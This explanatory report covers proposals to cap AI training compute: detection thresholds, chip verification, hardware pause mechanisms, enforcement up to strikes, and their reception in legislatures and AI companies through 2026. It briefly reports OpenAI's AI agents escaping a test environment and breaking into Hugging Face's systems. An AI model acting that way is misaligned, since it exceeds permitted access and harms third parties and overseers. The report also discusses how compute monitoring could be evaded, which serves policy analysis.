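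An H100 can do almost 2 × 10^15 operations per second in the 8-bit FP8 format. MIRI assumes that a training run uses half of this speed, which it calls realistic but optimistic. For 16 chips, that gives

speed = 16 × 0.99 × 10^15 ≈ 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second

time = 10^24 / (1.58 × 10^16) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 730 days

Doubling the number of chips halves the time needed, if the chips can share the work efficiently. The table also shows when MIRI expects governments to have registered clusters of each size.

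| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Expected registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 730 days | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

Governments would find clusters of each size, except the very largest, at about the time those clusters could finish a forbidden training run. For the smallest clusters, this timetable is much slower than the 120 days in the agreement's text.

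MIRI concedes that inspectors probably cannot reliably monitor clusters of 16 H100s. Such a cluster costs about $500,000, and neither satellites nor electricity records would reveal it. Inspectors would have to rely mostly on sales records, informants and surveillance of the black market. The main protection is that a training run on 16 H100s would take two years, longer than any before it, and someone might notice. In August 2025, Scher described a draft that set the threshold at eight H100s, which would need four years. The November agreement doubled the number but says it might have to return to eight.

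The calculation also assumes that each cluster works alone, but a group that combined several small clusters would need less time. MIRI therefore proposes counting chips in different places as one cluster if a fast connection links them or if they work together, and banning research into training across scattered sites.

### Checking what the chips compute

Most registered chips would keep running existing models, which is legal, so inspectors would have to distinguish that work from training. The agreement lists possible methods and leaves the choice to its technical body. Operators could declare what their chips have done, and inspectors could rerun a sample of that work to see whether the results match. Operators could also connect small groups of chips only by slow cables. This would hinder training, which requires the groups to exchange a lot of data, but would have little effect on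 running a model, which requires very little. If no method gives enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stay off.

Scher describes this research as early-stage. Chips that securely report their own work would reduce the need for inspectors, but MIRI cites an estimate that developing them would take two to five years. The agreement also allows lighter inspections at sites that matter for national security. That makes it easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but a rival would most suspect a secret project at those sites.

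MIRI judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to building a superintelligence, so inspectors could focus on training. Now that AI writes most of the industry's code, inspectors would also need to know what the models were being used for. That would take something like the audits Dean and Larsen propose.

### Inspections on request

If satellite pictures or an informant point to a hidden site, any member may request a challenge inspection. Once the Executive Council approves it, the host has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from another member country may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

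The United States and China must both agree to an inspection, so either could block one on its own soil. Miotti's treaty has a similar weakness because it sends suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where both countries have a veto. A refusal would look suspicious, and each country would keep watching the other with satellites and spies. But a government deciding whether to abandon the treaty would have to act on suspicion, without evidence from inside the suspected site.

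MIRI's proposed agreement relies heavily on whistleblowers. It voids confidentiality clauses that would silence them and offers asylum to them and their families. This asks a lot of both governments, because each would in effect promise not to punish citizens who reported its secret projects to its main rival.

### The Compute Pause Button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes building much of this control into chips and the chip trade. Its "Compute Pause Button" has a technical layer in the hardware, a layer of records that trace chips and their users, and a regulatory layer that limits who may make and buy chips. The table shows how far each part had developed by 2025.

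| Layer | Mechanism | State in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | A sealed supervisor processor counts operations and stops the chip at the cap | Several years of research needed |
| Technical | A chip stops when it has used up a licensed number of operations | Possible within a year through software updates, but easy to tamper with |
| Technical | Limits on connections prevent chips from forming large clusters | Possible within a year, but distributed training weakens it |
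| Technical | Chips encrypt a trained model until an outside body releases the key | One to five years of research needed |
| Records | Registers track chips, chipmaking equipment and owners | Proposed, with precedents in nuclear safeguards |
| Records | Cloud companies check the identity and purpose of large customers | Standard in banking; US rules proposed for foreign cloud customers |
| Regulatory | Governments control chip exports | In force |
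| Regulatory | Governments set quotas for chip production | None for AI chips; the US has quotas for controlled drugs |

Only export controls were fully in operation, and they restrict who can get chips, not how much computation a training run uses. Limits on connections between chips may not work for long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a January 2025 result in which researchers at Google DeepMind got comparable performance while cutting data traffic between chips during training to about a hundredth of what had previously been required.

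The supervisor processor would be the most useful part for enforcing a cap. Dalrymple, who proposed the rising limit, co-wrote a 2024 report on the design. Each processor would attach a receipt to its results, recording how much computation had gone into them. An inspector could trace the receipts back to the random numbers with which training began and add up the total. This could automate much of the ancestry count that Dalrymple's rule requires.

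The licensed budget could be ready sooner but is much cruder, because it counts every operation, whether the chip is training a model or answering customers' questions. A chip doing 10^15 operations per second would use up a budget of 10^21 in under 12 days. A thousand chips, each with that budget, could together do 10^24 FLOP. The regulator would have to renew licences constantly and would still not know what the chips had done. But it could stop them all by refusing to renew, so this method suits a general pause better than a cap on individual training runs.

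### Why a moving limit is harder to check

As the limit falls, smaller clusters become capable of a forbidden run, so the monitoring threshold has to fall too to preserve the 730 days. With threefold progress a year, the threshold would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. With sixfold progress, it would reach a single chip in about a year and a half. If research restrictions limited progress to six months' worth a year, that would take about five years, but inspectors would still end up searching for single chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* warns that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and considers monitoring them morally undesirable.

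A rising limit makes small clusters less of a problem. If the cap grew by 44 per cent in a year, 16 H100s would need about 1,050 days to reach it instead of 730. But inspectors would have to establish when a run took place as well as how large it was, whereas under a fixed cap an oversized run stays illegal whatever its date. At an increase of 0.1 per cent a day, a model that is 10 per cent over the limit becomes legal after about three months, so a developer could train it early in secret and declare it later.

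Governments also have to agree on the count that applies on each date. If two inspectors' counts of the same training run differ by 10 per cent, their dates for when the schedule permits it differ by three months. If the limit is built into hardware, someone also has to change it on every chip through updates that all members trust. Licensed budgets are easier to adjust, since the regulator can issue a larger or smaller one at the next renewal.

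### Chinese regulators and local officials

Foreign inspectors cannot do all the daily work of enforcement. *A Narrow Path* gives much of it to independent national regulators, which could stop training runs, prosecute individuals and dissolve companies. In 2025, critics doubted that regulators in China could be this independent, expecting pressure from the central government, local governments and the companies themselves. A regulator that overlooked one under-reported training run might later become complicit in a much larger one.

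Local enforcement in China could be uneven. The central government appoints capable regulators, but local officials carry out much of the work and have strong career incentives to bring in growth and investment. A local government with a successful AI company might help it delay inspections. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong did something similar during the air pollution campaign of 2013 to 2017, under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors until the central government sent its own inspection teams.

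The critics would therefore require competence and verifiable results rather than independence. Their model is China's civil nuclear industry, which the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects alongside Chinese agencies within Party-led ministries. Central inspection teams could deal with local obstruction. Foreign experts could provide equipment and training, which would also let them see how local officials worked.

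These measures help if the central government wants companies to obey, but they would not stop the government itself from cheating, and stronger central control could make cheating easier. MIRI's approach addresses government cheating more directly by putting American and Chinese inspectors in the same facilities. The critics also expect China to have less reason to comply as it learns to make its own advanced chips, because trade restrictions would hurt it less. They note that the United States is already in that position. To keep both countries participating, they suggest rewards such as leading roles in joint projects and a share of the profits from safe AI.

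### From trade measures to military strikes

The drafts differ widely in what happens to someone who breaks the rules.

| Draft | Possible response to a violation |
|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Report to the UN Security Council; no penalties specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | Stopped projects, lost licences, prosecutions, dissolved companies |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Fines, lost licences, disabled chips, trade restrictions |
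| MIRI's agreement | Closer monitoring, surrender of chips, trade sanctions, visa bans, frozen assets, sabotage, military strikes |

Fines can work against companies. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the example of TD Bank, which the US Treasury fined $1.3 billion in 2024 for failing to check its customers properly. States are harder to deter. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite international sanctions.

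MIRI's procedure is fast by diplomatic standards. An accused country has five days to explain itself, and an inspection can follow a day after the council orders it. In those six days, about 2,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP. But MIRI set the cap some way below the level it fears, and much larger runs take longer, such as 117 days for 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 H100s.

If other measures fail, or in an emergency, Article XII lets any member sabotage, seize or destroy AI hardware, even in countries that never joined. The attack must be necessary and proportionate, and the attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory, and the other members promise not to retaliate. MIRI notes that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but it prefers to state them openly to make deterrence clearer and misuse harder. The precedents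 it cites include Stuxnet, a cyberweapon that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Two months after those strikes, Scher did not think anyone yet knew how effective they had been.

MIRI bases this article on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. The attacker also judges the evidence and could be wrong, as the United States was when it invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons stockpiles that did not exist. The Executive Council reviews each attack afterwards, but the United States or China could veto a finding against itself.

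The threat is also least credible against the countries most able to build a superintelligence. An attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a nuclear war, so in practice the threat would mainly apply to weaker states with few chips. It could also discourage countries from declaring their chips, because a register of monitored sites would show attackers where to strike. MIRI regards this exposure as an advantage, since rivals can watch and disable concentrated chips more easily.

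The case for strikes rests on MIRI's belief that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. A government that shares this belief may accept the risk of war, but one that doubts it will see a treaty that licenses attacks on commercial property. MIRI also mentions less violent ways to disable a country's chips. Rivals could install shutdown switches in each other's clusters, require several countries' approval for chips to keep working, or place data centres in third countries. The switches and the approval system depend on secure hardware that did not exist in 2025, but governments could begin moving data centres abroad with existing technology, as Plan A proposes.

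## How the proposals were received

By early December 2026, no country had capped training compute, whether with a fixed, falling or rising limit. Several proposals did find supporters, and in 2026 the leading AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down. Very few supporters, in politics or industry, endorsed a specific figure in FLOP.

### Attention without adoption

Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME* got the quickest official response. On 30 March 2023, the day after it appeared, a reporter at the White House quoted his prediction that everyone on Earth would die without an indefinite pause. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, joked about the reporter's delivery and then pointed to the administration's existing work on AI. The Future of Life Institute's letter, published the week before, gathered more than 30,000 signatures, but no leading company announced the six-month pause it called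 for.

Dalrymple's *Compute Thresholds* had a much smaller audience, mostly of people already working on AI safety, but it affected later drafts, since Aguirre and Hausenloy both referred readers to it. Britain's state research agency, ARIA, took more interest in Dalrymple's other work and put him in charge of a £59 million programme, which aims to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees and does not limit anyone's compute.

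Bilge published his open letter shortly before the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The letter's wording was unclear enough that one sympathetic reader asked whether its "thresholds" meant maximum limits, so signing it did not clearly mean supporting a cap. His TAISC draft and Miotti's treaty drew comments on specialist forums, and Miotti reused parts of TAISC, but no government proposed either text as a basis for negotiations. One commenter thought that Miotti's promise to share the benefits of AI worldwide might make some countries less willing to sign.

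PauseAI had more success with a narrower demand than with its proposed pause, which would ban models more powerful than GPT-4. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter it had organised. The letter accused Google of breaking a promise to publish safety information about a new model and asked the company to keep that commitment.

The 2025 proposals fared no better with governments. No legislature took up the caps in *Keep the Future Human*. That October, the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre leads, found far more support for a short statement that contained no numbers. The statement called for a ban on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty drew almost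 no official response, although one of its proponents, Otto Barten, had presented the idea in *TIME*.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI's agreement later appeared in conference proceedings, but no government has endorsed it. Praise for the book is weak evidence of support for the agreement, since a reader can accept the book's warning and still reject a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

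### ControlAI and the legislators

Miotti's organisation, ControlAI, got much further with politicians. After publishing *A Narrow Path* in October 2024, it wrote to British parliamentarians, mostly without an introduction, and asked to brief them. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) put the number of supporters at more than 100 by December 2025. By May 2026, 125 had signed, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. These signatures came from just over 160 meetings. Members of the public also sent more than 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website tools, but those probably brought in only five to ten supporters.

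The legislators signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which warns that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. The statement does not mention compute or a 20-year halt, so a member of parliament could sign it and still oppose most of *A Narrow Path*.

ControlAI then drafted a bill with help from parliamentary lawyers and presented it to the prime minister's office. It also advised on a 2026 amendment, backed by more than ten MPs, that would let the government order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. This was apparently the first time that binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk had come before the British parliament. The power resembles the emergency system that Miotti proposed for MAGIC in 2023, but the government would use it only after something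 had gone wrong.

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligent systems. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Sobel had introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which mainly gives backbenchers a chance to make a case. Such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

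Two weeks later, an American bill went further. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed both a ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar propose that the pause last until a new federal agency is running and has set clear rules for reviewing models. Individuals who violate the ban or the pause would face up to 20 years in prison.

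Sanders and Casar's proposal is a conditional pause, but its condition is much easier to meet than PauseAI's. Congress could meet it by funding an agency and waiting for it to write rules, even if nobody had solved the alignment problem. The separate ban on superintelligence would remain, but its scope is uncertain because their definition includes AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. A strict regulator might apply that definition to models already on sale, and their summary gives no compute figure to show whether the ban would cover them.

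### What governments did instead

Miotti had hoped in 2023 that countries would be ready to sign a compute treaty at a summit six months after Bletchley. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on understanding it. The next summit, held in Seoul about six months later, produced voluntary commitments from 16 companies rather than a treaty. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. This is nominally a conditional pause, but each company decides when it applies.

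Governments moved further from limits at later summits. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration in Paris in February 2025, and the event had been renamed the AI Impact Summit when governments met in New Delhi a year later.

The EU's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety and reporting duties on large developers, but none of their compute thresholds rises or falls on a schedule.

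The Trump administration came closest to imposing a binding limit, though on releases. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how Anthropic suspended two of its newest models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. Officials made these decisions with few published rules. The decisions had commercial consequences, but they did not prevent a company from training a stronger model and using it internally.

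In the autumn of 2026, AI leaders signed an accord with the president that was only "morally binding". The United States and China also set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI had suggested secure channels of this kind as an early step towards their agreement, but rival states often set up hotlines, so the idea may not have come from their proposal.

### What the polls asked

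Supporters of a pause often argue that governments lag behind public opinion. PauseAI cites polls in which 64 to 69 per cent of respondents supported a pause. The upper figure matches the result of an April 2023 YouGov survey of American adults. YouGov first told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because of profound risks to society, then asked whether they would support or oppose "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development".

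The introduction probably raised support, since it mentioned experts on only one side. The proposal also covered only six months and was vague about which AI it applied to. Someone who would accept six months might not accept a limit that falls for twenty years, and "some kinds" of AI could mean anything from image generators to weapons.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an October poll of Americans by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast. People can hold this view because they fear for their jobs, dislike chatbots in schools or worry about extinction. Many of them might prefer safety tests, or help for workers, to a ban on large training runs.

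To measure support for a compute cap, a pollster would have to describe its drawbacks. The pollster might ask whether the government should forbid companies to train models better than those already available, even if medical research slowed and other countries had not yet agreed. The answers would still depend on the wording, but they would at least be about the policy. Existing polls do suggest that the public would not be hostile to a politician who proposed some kind of slowdown.

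### *Pacing the Frontier*

The companies' position changed in the summer of 2026. On 4 June, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. A week later, employees of the leading companies published a joint letter. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200.

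*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warns that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. It argues that no company or country wants to slow down alone, so it asks the US government to back international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

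About half of the letter's signatures came from one company. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) quotes a count comparing the signatures on the first evening with staff numbers on LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of staff who had signed | Signatures | Staff, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google, including DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

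About 96 per cent of staff at these companies had not signed the letter by then, though many may not have seen it. The seniority of the signatories matters more than their number. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI helped to shape the wording, so the letter was not purely a staff protest against management.

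The signatories disagreed about what should come next. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy in Washington, told Nolan that many of the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The text suits both groups because it calls only for tools and sets no limit, date or condition for using them.

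Soares, the president of MIRI, thought the letter was too weak. He called it "decent by the standards of 2024" and complained that it described possible extinction as an outcome that "is not guaranteed" to be good. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it at once. Mowshowitz replied that the letter was about as explicit as it could be without losing important signatures. He is probably right, and other texts faced the same trade-off between explicitness and support.

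| Text | Support | Limit on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's pause letter, 2023 | More than 30,000 signatures | No figure; refers to GPT-4 |
| Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement, 2025 | More than 100,000 signatures | None |
| ControlAI's statement | 125 British legislators by May 2026 | None |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | More than 1,200 employees and two companies | None |
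| Treaty texts by Bilge, Miotti and MIRI | No government | Bans starting between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the treaties, because open letters are meant to collect signatures, while treaties are meant to be negotiated. But governments have not taken up a treaty text, though they could have at any time since 2023.

### The antitrust suit

In September, Amodei (2026) went beyond the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every leading company admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

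The political scientist David Karpf (2026) was more suspicious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in that position might well like rules that preserve its lead. This doesn't show that the rules would be bad, but it is a good reason for someone other than the leading company to write them.

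Days later, on 18 September, a group of chatbot subscribers made a similar accusation in a lawsuit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs allege that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Amodei had already asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

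The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that public statements amount to an agreement, and American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. A pact between companies to train smaller models would be riskier, because customers could call it a cartel that withholds better products. A limit imposed by statute or treaty avoids most of this difficulty. The suit therefore gives companies that sincerely want a limit a reason to ask governments for one, as the 2023 drafters did from the start.

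### OpenAI's limits on capability

By October, the discussion had turned from how fast AI should advance to how far. Newton (2026) reports in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* that several speakers at The Curve, a conference for AI executives, officials and campaigners, said the world may want to limit how intelligent AI systems can become, but offered few details. Newton notes that no single company or country could impose such a limit, and that the US government opposed the idea.

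OpenAI made the idea public on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue that developers should keep building smarter AI but there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) sets out their two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer must show it has adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

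To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. It follows directly from the pretraining loss that Pachocki had proposed a week earlier:

perplexity = e^L

Here L is the average loss per token (a word or piece of a word). A perplexity of 3 means that the model's prediction of the next token is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum, and loosening the limit would mean lowering that minimum. All companies would have to test their models on the same text and allow for differences in how the models divide it into tokens. Perplexity would also miss the gains from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan pointed out about loss.

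Under OpenAI's proposal, the limit rises over time, as in Dalrymple's, but only after someone has shown that the next step is safe, as under a conditional pause. Unlike the earlier drafts, the proposal also ties the limit to human ability, so people who became more capable with the help of AI tools could justify more capable AI. It is hard to see how a regulator would measure this.

Altman and Brockman give no starting limit. According to Constantin, they say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but not who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. They say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and that pausing work on its most capable models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing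 Too Fast*, was unimpressed, noting that Altman runs one of the companies responsible for the speed he complains about. Altman and Brockman's essay addresses this objection by arguing for shared rules on the grounds that a company that slows down alone will fall behind.

The leading companies still did not agree on how far to go. On the day OpenAI published its essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. In the same announcement, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

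### Whether the drafts had any influence

The companies' proposals came three years after the first drafts, but there is little sign that the drafts caused them. OpenAI had suggested a limit on compute growth in February 2023, a month before Yudkowsky's essay. When company leaders explained their change of mind in 2026, they pointed to the automation of AI research and the break-in at Hugging Face, both of which they had seen in their own laboratories.

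Amodei mentions one of the early appeals, the Future of Life Institute's letter, only to say that pausing "made little sense back then". He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them, which is close to Belrose's objection from that year. Amodei still disagrees with most of the drafters, who wanted to stop before models became powerful enough for that.

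AI companies' own policies are also a closer precedent than any treaty for OpenAI's demand for safeguards at each threshold. Since September 2023, Anthropic has had a policy of tightening its precautions as its models gain dangerous abilities, and most of its leading rivals have copied the policy in some form. OpenAI could have arrived at its proposal by turning these private rules into shared ones.

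The campaigns may still have had some indirect effect. Mowshowitz thinks it mattered that the July letter spoke of pacing instead of a pause, slowdown or shutdown. If the organisers chose that word deliberately, they had noticed the earlier campaigns, though perhaps mainly as examples of what to avoid. The letter also began to influence new proposals. Within a week of the employees' request for tools, the AI Futures Project supplied detailed ones.

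The evidence is stronger for legislators. ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, recruited British parliamentarians, had a bill drafted and published the letter in support of Sobel's ban, so the idea's progress at Westminster can be traced. In Washington the connection is less clear. One of Sanders and Casar's definitions of superintelligence is AI able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity". This closely resembles the definition in MIRI's two treaty texts, so someone involved in the bill may have read them, although the bill's summary does not include MIRI's compute cap.
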